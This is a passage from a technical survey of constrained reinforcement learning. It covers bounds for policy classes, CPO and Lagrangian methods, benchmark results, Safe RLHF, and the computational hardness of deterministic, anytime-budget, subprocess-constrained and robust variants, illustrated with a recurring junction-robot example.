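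A small example shows that the printed bound can fail. A robot earns 1 for each step it starts at its post, where it chooses whether to stay, and nothing after it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth 10. Suppose every policy the network can represent has at least a 0.001 probability of leaving at each step. This class is $\varepsilon$-universal with $\varepsilon = 0.002$, and its best value is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.999) \approx 9.911$. The loss is 0.089, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.02 but is within the corrected bound of 0.2. Under the corrected bound, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires $\varepsilon$ to be 100 times smaller for the same guarantee, other things being equal.

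The theorem also concerns the dual value, not the best single policy. For the tied robot, the dual value equals $V^*$, while the best single policy is 0.5625 worse. The difference cannot be this large for a nearly universal class. Such a class contains a policy close to the best unrestricted policy for slightly tightened limits. If the tightening covers the possible change in costs between these two policies, the policy in the class meets the original limits. It loses at most the change in reward between the two policies plus the reward lost by tightening the limits, and this sum gives the same corrected bound.

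It is less clear how close real networks come to universality. The tied class has $\varepsilon = 1$, because its best imitation of $x = 0$, $y = 1$ is $\theta = 1/2$. The largest possible difference between two distributions is 2. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use typically output only a distribution's mean, and sometimes its variance. A robot that should pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability can't do so with a single bell curve over steering angles. If the curve is centred between the two routes, the most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle.

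In their grid world, they tested coarser policy classes by making groups of neighbouring cells share action probabilities. The duality gap grew as the groups became larger, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

Even with a universal policy class, training error remains a problem. The convergence theorem assumes that the learning algorithm maximises the Lagrangian to within $\delta$, and $\delta$ appears directly in the final bound. For the tied robot with only the delay limit, gradient ascent from a small $\theta$ gives a $\delta$ of at least 3, as large as the range of reward values. A bigger network reduces $\varepsilon$, but the theorem does not imply that it also reduces $\delta$.

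### Convex approximations and stationary points

One alternative is to give up the global guarantee and aim for a stationary point. Yu and colleagues do this with successive convex relaxation, which uses convex quadratic approximations. In each round, they average the new approximations with those from earlier rounds, solve the resulting convex problem and move the parameters part of the way towards its solution.

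For the tied robot with only the delay limit of $3/16$, suppose the estimates are exact, the quadratic coefficient is 1, and the method takes full steps without averaging. From $\theta = 0$ it moves to 0.161, 0.231 and 0.249, and converges to $1/4$, where the value is 1.5625. With the same settings, it moves from $\theta = 0.8$ in a single step to the global optimum at $\theta = 1$, where the value is 4.

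Their theorem is consistent with both outcomes. It guarantees that if some subsequence of the parameters converges, its limit is almost surely a stationary point of the original problem. This requires suitably shrinking step sizes, smooth reward and cost functions, and a form of Slater's condition for the limiting approximation. The method must also start from a feasible policy, unless every stationary point of the excess-cost minimisation problem is feasible.

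Without a feasible start, the method can get stuck at an infeasible policy, as the tied robot shows. At $\theta = 1/2$ the delay cost is at its highest, so its slope is zero and the approximation is $1/4 + (\theta - 1/2)^2$, which never falls to the limit of $3/16$. The approximate excess is smallest at $\theta = 1/2$, so the method stays there, although every other policy has a lower delay cost. Sampling noise would probably dislodge it in practice. Yu and colleagues reached a feasible point in every run of their experiments.

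Those experiments used the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with quadratic costs in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control. The system had 15 state variables and 8 controls, and the controller was a matrix. Over 50 repetitions, their method took an average of 604 iterations to come within 0.02 per cent of its minimum, while a Lagrangian method took 5,464. At that point, the values of the objective being minimised were nearly identical, at 30.694 and 30.699.

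The agreement suggests that neither method was stuck at a much worse solution than the other. It does not show that either found the global optimum, which the experiment did not compute separately. The problem is also favourable, because policy-gradient methods provably reach the global optimum in a version of it without the constraint. Both methods searched only among linear controllers, but the best controller under a constraint may be nonlinear.

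### What constrained policy optimization approximates

*Constrained Policy Optimization* addresses a different weakness, constraint violations during training. Ideally, each update of its method, CPO, would find the best feasible policy within a small distance of the current one. This distance defines a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on its local estimates. But checking whether a new policy is feasible requires knowing its costs, and the agent has data only from the current policy.

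CPO therefore estimates the new policy's reward and costs as if it visited each state as often as the old policy does. This problem is still impractical to solve for a large network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear functions of the weights, and the distance between the two policies with a quadratic one. The resulting problem is convex, with one multiplier for each cost limit and one for the trust region. CPO computes these multipliers from scratch in each update, whereas a primal-dual method gradually adjusts stored values. A line search then shortens the step if the sampled estimates indicate a violation.

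If CPO could solve the problem with the old visit frequencies exactly, the cost of the new policy would satisfy

$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is now the size of the trust region, measured by average KL divergence, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound holds for any policy class that contains the current policy, including neural networks. But it can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100.

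The tied robot shows why small violations occur. Suppose only the collision limit of $1/4$ applies and the robot is at $\theta = 0.4$. The linear approximation to its collision cost is $0.16 + 0.8(\theta - 0.4)$. If the trust region is wide enough, this allows $\theta$ to rise to 0.5125, where the true cost is 0.263, slightly above the limit. The next update brings $\theta$ back to about 0.500. If only the delay limit applies, the robot at $\theta = 1/4$ cannot move up, because the linear approximation predicts a violation for every larger $\theta$. The approximation therefore excludes the upper interval, where the optimum lies.

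The original CPO experiments covered five combinations of robot and task, each with one constraint, and used networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to its limit, while a primal-dual method with equivalent trust-region steps often overshot or undershot. The primal-dual method was also sensitive to its starting multiplier. In the simplest environments, a value of 1,000 kept it within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. In most of the tests, both methods constrained a more cautious cost, which also counted the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Comparison with an unconstrained learner showed that the limits mattered, but no experiment compared the methods with the best constrained policy.

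*CSPO* describes a later variant, C-TRPO, whose distance measure includes a barrier term intended to exclude every unsafe policy from the trust region. This addresses violations during training, but a local search that stays inside the feasible set still cannot move between disconnected parts of that set.

### When constraints pull against each other

With several constraints, the gradients of two costs may conflict, meaning that a step straight down one gradient raises the other cost. This also happens at the ordinary junction when $x = y = 0.6$. The gradient of the collision cost is then $(0.6, 0.6)$ and that of the delay cost is $(0.4, -0.6)$, so their inner product is negative, at $-0.12$. The robot can still lower both costs at once by entering the corridor less often.

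At any infeasible policy, the agent can take a small step that reduces every violation if some policy is feasible, the agent can set every action probability separately and every policy visits every state. As in the proof that a KKT point is a global optimum, the agent can move its occupancy measure slightly towards that of any feasible policy, which lowers every cost that exceeds its limit. Conflicting gradients can still make progress slow.

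In a limited policy class, two violated constraints can conflict so that no small change to the policy reduces both violations. At $\theta = 0.6$, the tied robot exceeds both the collision limit of $1/4$ and the delay limit of $3/16$. Lowering $\theta$ reduces collisions but increases delays, and raising it does the reverse. A common remedy when one network learns several tasks is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient. Here that would remove both gradients entirely, because they point in opposite directions along the single parameter $\theta$.

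The outcome then depends on which constraint the algorithm treats first, a choice that CRPO, the switching method of Xu and colleagues, leaves open. Suppose CRPO allows no tolerance and takes small steps. If it picks the delay limit whenever the robot violates both limits, it raises $\theta$ to $3/4$ and keeps it near there, with a collision cost of 0.56, more than twice the limit. If it picks the collision limit instead, $\theta$ falls below $1/2$, where lowering it further reduces both costs, and the robot reaches the feasible interval. CRPO's guarantee rules out the first outcome when each state-action pair has its own parameter, but not when parameters are shared.

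Common benchmarks are a poor test of this problem because they often combine all violations into a single cost. In a task with five kinds of violation and one budget, an agent can offset more of one kind with less of another, and there is only one cost gradient.

### Do the methods keep to their limits?

Results differ across recent comparisons on whether Lagrangian and trust-region methods satisfy their constraints. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, compared CPO with two variants on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. CPO earned relatively high rewards, but its cost stayed near or above the limit for long periods, unlike in its original experiments. Lagrangian methods in the study also exceeded the limit for long periods.

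In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result for a Lagrangian method in a larger comparison. They ran seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten random seeds and always with 500 million training steps. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. For each method, the table gives the number of the 24 task levels on which it achieved the highest reward among the safe methods, and the share of levels on which it was safe.

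| Method | How it handles the cost | Highest safe reward | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | penalty that rises after violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switching between reward and cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | learned multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | multiplier set by a feedback controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | cost subtracted from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | remaining budget added to the state | 1 | 25% |

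An unconstrained method won the other two levels. PPOLag was the safest method, although it rarely earned the highest reward. CRAX and *SteinGate* may disagree partly because CRAX reports the cost of the final policy, while the *SteinGate* comparison concerns costs throughout training. A method that oscillates early and settles later would therefore look better in CRAX.

Researchers who propose changes to the multiplier update usually start from this oscillation. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to sensitive parameters and to the delay between a violation and the multiplier's response. They use a control technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations, but that figure does not measure how far the policies are from the optimum.

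The cap on the multiplier can matter as much as its update rule. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested three caps for an agent that learns from stored data. When a simulated drone had to fly in a circle, the average cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2, about a quarter of the limit with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10. On tasks where the cost was already low, a high cap could reduce the reward.

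Duality theory predicts this pattern. At the junction, a cap of 2 is below the optimal collision multiplier of 3, so the robot would run and collide in every episode. More training would not correct this, because the learner would already be maximising the weighted reward.

### How far from the global optimum?

Most benchmarks rank methods against each other, so the winner may still be far from the best feasible policy. One result from Tomilin and colleagues gives a lower bound on that gap. Most of the methods they tested are based on PPO, a learning algorithm with a setting called the clip that limits how much each update can change the policy. On a task in which the agent pushes a block to a goal, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81.

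The clip affects only training, not the task or the policies the network can represent. If the improved policies also kept to the limit, as PPOLag and PPOPID did under most settings, then the earlier policies earned less than half the reward attainable with the same network. Neither a duality gap nor a limited policy class can explain that shortfall. The improved reward was also higher than that of FOCOPS, so a ranking of algorithms can easily reflect tuning.

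Chance also affects rankings. With two random seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a method's score extended about 90 per cent of the mean either way, and with five seeds about 22 per cent. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30 per cent either way with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy. Runs with the same task, network and settings ended at very different values, as one would expect if some get stuck.

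In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) directly measured how far eight methods were from the global optimum. They used eight case studies from operations research, including managing inventories, scheduling power stations and blending raw materials. Most of the tasks are deterministic, so a commercial solver, Gurobi, can find the globally optimal plan even when the problem is nonconvex. They counted a case as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a method came within 35 per cent of the optimal reward and kept its violation cost below 25.

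At least one method achieved this in five of the eight cases, but none did on the blending problem or on two scheduling problems for chemical plants. TRPOLag, a Lagrangian method with trust-region steps, did best overall. It kept within the cost budget in five cases and met both criteria in three. P3O, which won most often in the CRAX comparison, did not meet both criteria in any case.

Even the successes are modest, since 35 per cent is a wide margin. In the deterministic cases, the true shortfall may also be larger than the measured one, because Gurobi had to satisfy every constraint exactly while the learners had a budget of 25 for violations. The best policy under the learners' looser constraints therefore earns at least as much as Gurobi's plan. In the one case study with random machine failures, the measured shortfall may instead be too large, because the reference plan had advance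 knowledge of the failures, which no learner could have.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the problems, in which a small change in an action can switch a different piece of equipment on or make a later step infeasible. The reward and cost therefore change abruptly, and gradients are a poor guide. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not rule out that the network cannot represent a good plan or that it was trained too little. One test would be to train the same network to imitate Gurobi's plan. If it could reproduce the plan, the policy class would not be the obstacle.

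### Fine-tuning language models

Constrained fine-tuning of language models also applies the CMDP to very large networks. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collects separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful a model's answers are. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. It then fine-tunes the language model to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

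If one treats a whole answer as a single action, the expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities of the answers, so the CMDP itself is convex. Such fine-tuning usually also subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, which keeps the answers similar to the original ones. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy among all possible ones is then known up to a normalising constant:

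$$\pi(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. It is unique, so the tie at the optimal multiplier that troubles the junction robot does not arise. The nonconvexity comes entirely from the network that has to represent this distribution.

*Safe RLHF* had human judges and GPT-4 compare its models' answers with those of other models. Such comparisons can show that one model is more helpful and less harmful than another, but not how close either is to the best policy within the cost limit. Computing that policy exactly would require a sum over all possible answers to each prompt.

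## Variants that are computationally hard

A finite CMDP with unrestricted randomised policies can be solved as a linear program, but several natural changes make it much harder. Many of the resulting problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

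The linear program relies on four assumptions. The average of two permitted occupancy measures must belong to a permitted policy. The reward and all the costs must be linear in the same occupancy measure. The limits must apply only to expected totals from the start of the episode. The designer must know the transition probabilities. Each variant below breaks one of these assumptions.

### Deterministic policies

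An operator may want a robot that always does the same thing in the same situation. Requiring a deterministic policy breaks the first premise, because averaging the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises. At the junction, the only feasible deterministic behaviour is always taking the detour, which earns 1 instead of 2.25. This is easy to find by checking all three courses of action, but a model with 100 states and two actions in each has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

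*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves that finding the best stationary deterministic policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route along the arcs of a graph can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) restates the construction. Each of the $n$ nodes becomes a state, and each arc becomes an action that moves the agent along it with certainty. The agent starts at node 1, and its discounted number of visits to node 1 must equal $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which a deterministic policy achieves only by following a Hamiltonian cycle.

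A stationary deterministic policy always leaves a node by the same arc. If the agent never returns to node 1, it makes one visit. If it returns every $k$ steps, its discounted number of visits is

$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

This number falls as $k$ grows, so the agent meets the requirement only if $k = n$. It must then visit $n$ different nodes, because revisiting any node other than node 1 would trap it in a loop that excludes node 1. A feasible deterministic policy therefore exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

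The exact requirement combines an upper and a lower limit, but one limit is enough to make the optimisation hard. If the agent must make at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ visits and tries to make as few as possible, it can reach that minimum only by following a Hamiltonian cycle.

A randomised policy can meet the requirement without ever completing a tour of all the nodes. In a five-node example by Eshragh and colleagues, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the required discounted number of visits to node 1 is 2.442. From node 1, the agent moves to node 4 with probability 0.81 and returns through node 5. Otherwise it moves to node 2 and then alternates between nodes 2 and 3 forever. Its discounted number of visits to node 1 is $1/(1 - 0.81 \times 0.9^3) = 2.442$, exactly as required.

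Every corner of the linear program's feasible region that is not a Hamiltonian cycle combines a short cycle through node 1 with a path that ends in a loop elsewhere. The agent randomises at exactly one node, using the one extra action that the bound on randomisation allows. A linear-programming solver can find such a corner quickly, but finding one does not show whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

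### Approximating the best deterministic policy

A simpler example shows why an approximate solution may be easier to find. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to one of $n$ corridors with equal probability. In corridor $i$, the robot can wait, which earns and costs nothing, or run, which earns $v_i$ and costs $w_i$. A deterministic policy chooses the set of corridors in which to run. Finding the best set within the cost limit is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The problem is easy if the robot may randomise. It then runs in the corridors with the highest ratio of value to cost until it reaches the limit, and randomises in the last one.

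The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but only when its numbers have many digits. Rounding the values gives a nearly optimal solution quickly. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Jeremy McMahan extends this idea to CMDPs with a finite horizon.

His algorithm reverses the problem and finds the lowest-cost policy whose value is at least a given demand. The demand is part of the agent's state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a value to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average assigned value is at least the current demand. The value assigned to the state that actually occurs becomes the next demand.

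Choosing these promises is a knapsack problem. The algorithm solves it approximately by going through the possible next states one at a time and rounding the running total. Because it rounds only values and not costs, the resulting policy stays fully within its budget.

With episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the deterministic optimum after computing time of order

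$$\frac{H^7\,|S|^5\,|A|\,r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

This is polynomial if $r_{\max}$ is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. For larger rewards, a second version guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum if no reward is negative. Polynomial time can still be very long. With ten steps, ten states, four actions, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $4 \times 10^{15}$ without the speed-up that the paper describes in an appendix.

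The result does not contradict Feinberg's, which concerns exact optima. It also allows the policy to use memory, in the form of the demand. This matters because an equally good approximation for stationary deterministic policies would solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem in polynomial time. With $\gamma = 1 - 1/n$, a cycle of $n-1$ steps makes at least $1/(3n)$ more discounted visits to node 1 than a cycle of $n$ steps, and such an approximation could detect this difference.

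The algorithm also handles only one limit. With two, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

If the operator needs an exact stationary policy, mixed-integer programming is an option, as Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, proposed. One such program adds a variable $z(s,a)$ to the linear program for every state and action. Each $z(s,a)$ must be 0 or 1, exactly one per state must be 1, and

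$$d(s,a) \le \frac{z(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This forces the occupancy measure to use only one action in each state. Solvers for such programs often work well in practice but can take exponential time.

### Deterministic policies in continuous spaces

With continuous states, deterministic policies can be as good as randomised ones. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, assume the model is non-atomic, meaning neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to a single state. This is common in physical systems, where small random disturbances affect every movement.

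In such a model, a deterministic policy can use the state in place of a coin flip. Suppose the junction robot also measures its exact position across the path, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and has no effect on rewards or costs, and takes a fresh measurement in the corridor. If it enters when the first reading is below $1/2$ and runs when the second is below $1/2$, then $x = y = 1/2$ and its value is 2.25, although it never randomises. Even a coarse sensor with three equally likely readings in each place helps. The robot can enter on one of the three readings and, once inside, run on two. This keeps both costs within their limits and earns $17/9$, or about 1.89, compared with 1 for the permanent detour.

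For non-atomic models, deterministic policies can therefore achieve every pair of reward and cost values that any policy can, and these pairs form a convex set. The proof of a zero duality gap requires only this convexity, so it holds even though the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set.

However, a zero gap does not make the best deterministic policy easy to compute. Rozada and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges by adding a penalty on large actions and assuming that a suitably penalised long-run value is concave in the action. This assumption rules out problems like the junction, where the robot must choose between distinct alternatives. The policy may also be less predictable than an operator expects. For example, the robot above appears to choose at random to anyone who cannot see the position readings.

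### Several discount factors

The second premise fails if the reward and the cost have different discount factors. Each then needs its own occupancy measure, and both measures must come from the same policy. For a stationary policy this means that

$$\frac{d_1(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_1(s,a')} = \frac{d_2(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_2(s,a')}$$

in every state that the policy visits. Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

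Stationary policies can also be far from optimal. Suppose a robot decides at every step whether to run, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.5 for the reward and 0.9 for the cost, and the total discounted cost can be at most 1. A robot that runs with the same probability $p$ at every step has a total cost of $10p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.1, which gives a value of 0.2. A robot that runs only at the first step also has a cost of 1, but its value is 1. Running early is better because the reward is discounted faster than the cost.

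Feinberg proved that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard in this setting, even if the policy may randomise. The graph example suggests why. Let $\tau$ be the random number of steps that a stationary policy takes to return to node 1, with $\gamma^\tau = 0$ if it never returns. The discounted number of visits is $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau])$. Now impose the earlier requirement for two discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\gamma^2$, so that

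$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] = \gamma^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{2\tau}] = \gamma^{2n}.$$

The second expectation equals the square of the first, so $\gamma^\tau$ has zero variance and the agent must always return after exactly $n$ steps. If the agent could revisit a node on the way, its stationary policy would sometimes repeat that loop and return later. The agent must therefore follow a Hamiltonian cycle. In the five-node example, the randomised policy makes the required number of discounted visits with $\gamma = 0.9$, but with $\gamma = 0.81$ it makes 1.76 instead of 1.54.

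An agent with memory can again avoid the requirement. In the same graph, it can travel from node 1 to 4, 5, 4, 5 and back to 1. It always returns after five steps without visiting nodes 2 and 3, but it has to remember whether it is at node 5 for the first or second time.

*Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) shows that if such a problem has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step, the policy may depend on time and randomise, with the usual bound on the number of extra actions that randomising adds. The paper also gives a linear-programming algorithm for approximate solutions.

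Linear programming can work here because, with a separate set of variables for each step, the designer can weight step $t$ using one discount factor in the objective and another in the constraint while keeping both linear. Steps far in the future hardly matter, since if the discount factors are at most 0.9 and each step contributes at most 1 before discounting, all the steps after the first 100 together add less than 0.0003 to any total.

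### Budgets that may never be exceeded

An expected-cost limit is inadequate when the cost is fuel and the limit is the size of the tank. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the cost so far to stay within a budget $B$ at every step of every possible episode:

$$\Pr\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right] = 1.$$

This breaks the third premise, because an occupancy measure contains only averages.

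With one budget, the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. At step $i$, the agent decides whether to take item $i$, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. Finding an optimal policy is therefore NP-hard, even with a single state, two actions and no randomness in the environment.

With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, by reduction from Partition, another classic NP-hard problem. Partition asks whether positive whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Let $W$ be their total. At step $i$, the robot must either run, which adds $w_i$ to its collision cost, or walk, which adds $w_i$ to its delay cost. Each budget is $W/2$. The two final costs always sum to $W$, so the robot meets both budgets only if each cost is exactly $W/2$. The numbers from the steps at which it runs then form one group, and the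 remaining numbers form the other.

For the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the robot can run in the first two steps and walk in the rest, since both groups sum to 15. For 7, 7 and 6, no division works, so no policy is feasible. Randomising cannot help, because every episode that can occur must be a valid division. If the limits applied only to expected costs, the robot could always meet both by running with probability $1/2$ at each step.

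Approximating the reward cannot avoid this difficulty, because an algorithm that returns a nearly optimal feasible policy must still find a feasible one.

Anytime budgets also reverse two facts about ordinary CMDPs. First, randomising no longer helps. Given any feasible randomised policy, the agent can instead take the most valuable of the actions the policy might take after each history. The resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much and never reaches a higher cost.

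Second, the agent needs to remember how much of its budget it has used. Suppose a first step costs the whole budget with probability $1/2$ and nothing otherwise, and the agent may then take an action that earns 10 and also costs the whole budget. An agent that remembers the first cost takes this action only if that cost was zero, and earns 5 on average. An agent that does not remember it can never take the action safely, so it earns nothing.

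The optimal value can jump when the budget changes slightly. With an anytime budget of 1 for each cost, the junction robot can always run and earn 4, but with budgets of 0.99 it can only take the detour and earn 1. Under expected-cost limits, the same change lowers the optimum only from 4 to 3.99.

McMahan and Zhu turn the problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the accumulated cost to the state. The size of this MDP depends on how many different totals can occur. If there are 50 costs, all whole numbers up to 100, no total exceeds 5,000, so the problem is easy. If the costs have 50 digits each, every subset of them may have a different total. Rounding the costs keeps the number of totals manageable and gives a policy that earns at least the optimal value but may slightly exceed the budget. This works if the largest possible cost is not too large compared with the budget or the size of the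 model.

For a single budget, McMahan's later algorithm rounds values instead of costs, so it satisfies the budget constraint exactly and loses only a little reward.

### Limits after every history

A weaker requirement than an anytime budget is to limit the expected future cost after every history the policy can reach. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set this limit to $\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the current state. For example, a robot that has just entered a crowded room should be acceptably safe from then on, even if it rarely enters such rooms.

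The optimal policy at the junction fails this test because its expected collision cost is $1/4$ at the start of an episode but $1/2$ once the robot is in the corridor, twice the limit. If both limits of $1/4$ also apply in the corridor, no behaviour there is acceptable, because the two expected costs sum to 1. The robot must then always take the detour, and the optimal value falls from 2.25 to 1. With only the collision limit, the stricter requirement does not lower the optimal value, because the best policy of the ordinary CMDP with that limit, which is to always enter the corridor and then run with probability $1/4$, already satisfies it.

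The third premise fails again because occupancy measures merge histories that lead to the same state. In an example by Gan and Mandal, episodes start in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and both lead to $s_3$. In $s_3$, the agent can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in the other two states. An agent with memory takes the action only if it came from $s_2$, and its value is $\gamma/2$. A stationary policy has the same action probabilities in $s_3$ whichever state came before, so the limit in $s_1$ prevents it from ever taking the action, and its value is 0.

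The recovery formula would turn the policy with memory into a stationary one that takes the action half the time. The overall reward and cost would be the same, but the expected cost from $s_1$ would be $\gamma/2$ instead of 0.

Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, including when the policy may exceed each limit by a small constant. They reduce from an NP-hard problem about logical formulas made up of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$". The problem is to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from those in which every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of clauses unsatisfied.

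In the corresponding model, each episode begins at a random clause, and the agent chooses one of its three terms. It then moves to a state for that term's variable, where it can either collect a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 or stop. Choosing a positive term such as $x_1$ already earns the reward and uses up the cost limit, so the agent must then stop. Choosing a negative term such as "not $x_4$" earns nothing, so the agent must collect the reward at the variable's state. A stationary policy does the same thing at that state however the agent got there, so its choices assign true or false to each variable. The policy earns the full reward for every clause only if that assignment satisfies the formula.

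An agent with memory can stop after a positive term and collect after a negative one, even if both involve the same variable. It therefore earns the full reward for any formula without solving the logical problem.

Gan and Mandal compute policies with memory without listing histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For each state, they compute the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that an agent can still achieve from that state without breaking a later limit.

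Their algorithm, value-set iteration, starts with sets large enough to contain every conceivable pair. In each round, it keeps a pair only if the agent can produce it by randomising over actions in the present state and then achieving pairs from the next states' current sets. It also removes any pair whose cost exceeds the state's limit. The sets can only shrink, and they converge to the correct ones.

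At the junction with only the collision limit, the corridor's set starts as the line segment from $(3,0)$, for walking, to $(4,1)$, for running, and the limit cuts it off at $(3.25, 0.25)$. The junction's set then contains all mixtures of this shorter segment and the detour's pair $(1,0)$, and its highest reward is 3.25. When the delay limit also applies, each set contains triples of one reward and two costs. The corridor's set is then empty, which leaves only the detour.

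The agent uses a target pair to decide how to act. At each step, it looks for action probabilities and new target pairs for the possible next states that together produce the current pair. The current pair therefore summarises the whole history in two numbers.

Exact sets can have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid with spacing $(1-\gamma)\min(\varepsilon, \delta/2)$. For a fixed discount factor, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The resulting policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value any exactly feasible policy achieves, and exceeds no limit by more than $\delta$.

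With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and rewards and costs between $-1$ and 1, the grid has about 16 million points per state. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of costs, so a second cost raises it to about 64 billion. The published program searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. On an example with four states, five actions and one cost, it converged after 37 rounds. The method also requires a known model.

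### Uncertain transition models

A robust CMDP drops the fourth premise. The designer knows only a set of possible transition models. The policy must satisfy every limit under the worst of them, and the objective is the worst-case reward. The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for a cost, so no single occupancy measure gives all the values.

Suppose the designer of the junction robot knows only that between 0 and 10 per cent of detours lead into the corridor by mistake. The costs are highest at 10 per cent, when the robot ends up in the corridor with probability $0.1 + 0.9x$. This probability must be at most $1/2$, so the best robust policy has $x = 4/9$ and $y = 1/2$. The reward is lowest, at 2.11, when no detour goes wrong. The uncertainty therefore lowers the guaranteed value by 0.14.

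It can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where each step earns 1. It can stay there or try to go to $s_1$, which succeeds with an unknown probability between $1/4$ and $3/4$. From $s_1$ it always returns to $s_0$. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of visits to $s_1$ must be at least $\rho$.

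If the agent tries to go with probability $q$ whenever it is in $s_0$, its reward is lowest when attempts succeed most often, and its number of visits is lowest when they succeed least often. The two worst-case values are

$$\text{reward} = \frac{16}{8+3q}, \qquad \text{visits} = \frac{2q}{8+q}.$$

| $q$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8/17 | 1.7 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 16/11 | 2/9 |

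For $\rho = 1/9$, the best stationary policy is $q = 8/17$, with a value of 1.7. In general the optimal value is $3/(1+\rho) - 1$, which is convex in $\rho$, but the proof that the duality gap is zero requires a concave function. The dual value lies on the straight line between the two extreme policies. Here it is halfway between 2 and $16/11$, at $19/11$ or about 1.727, so the duality gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027.

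The paper's numerical illustration uses $\rho = 1$ and reports a gap of $21/22$. That gap cannot be right, because no policy in the example guarantees more than $2/9$ visits, so no policy is feasible at $\rho = 1$. The general conclusion still holds, since the gap is positive for $\rho = 1/9$.

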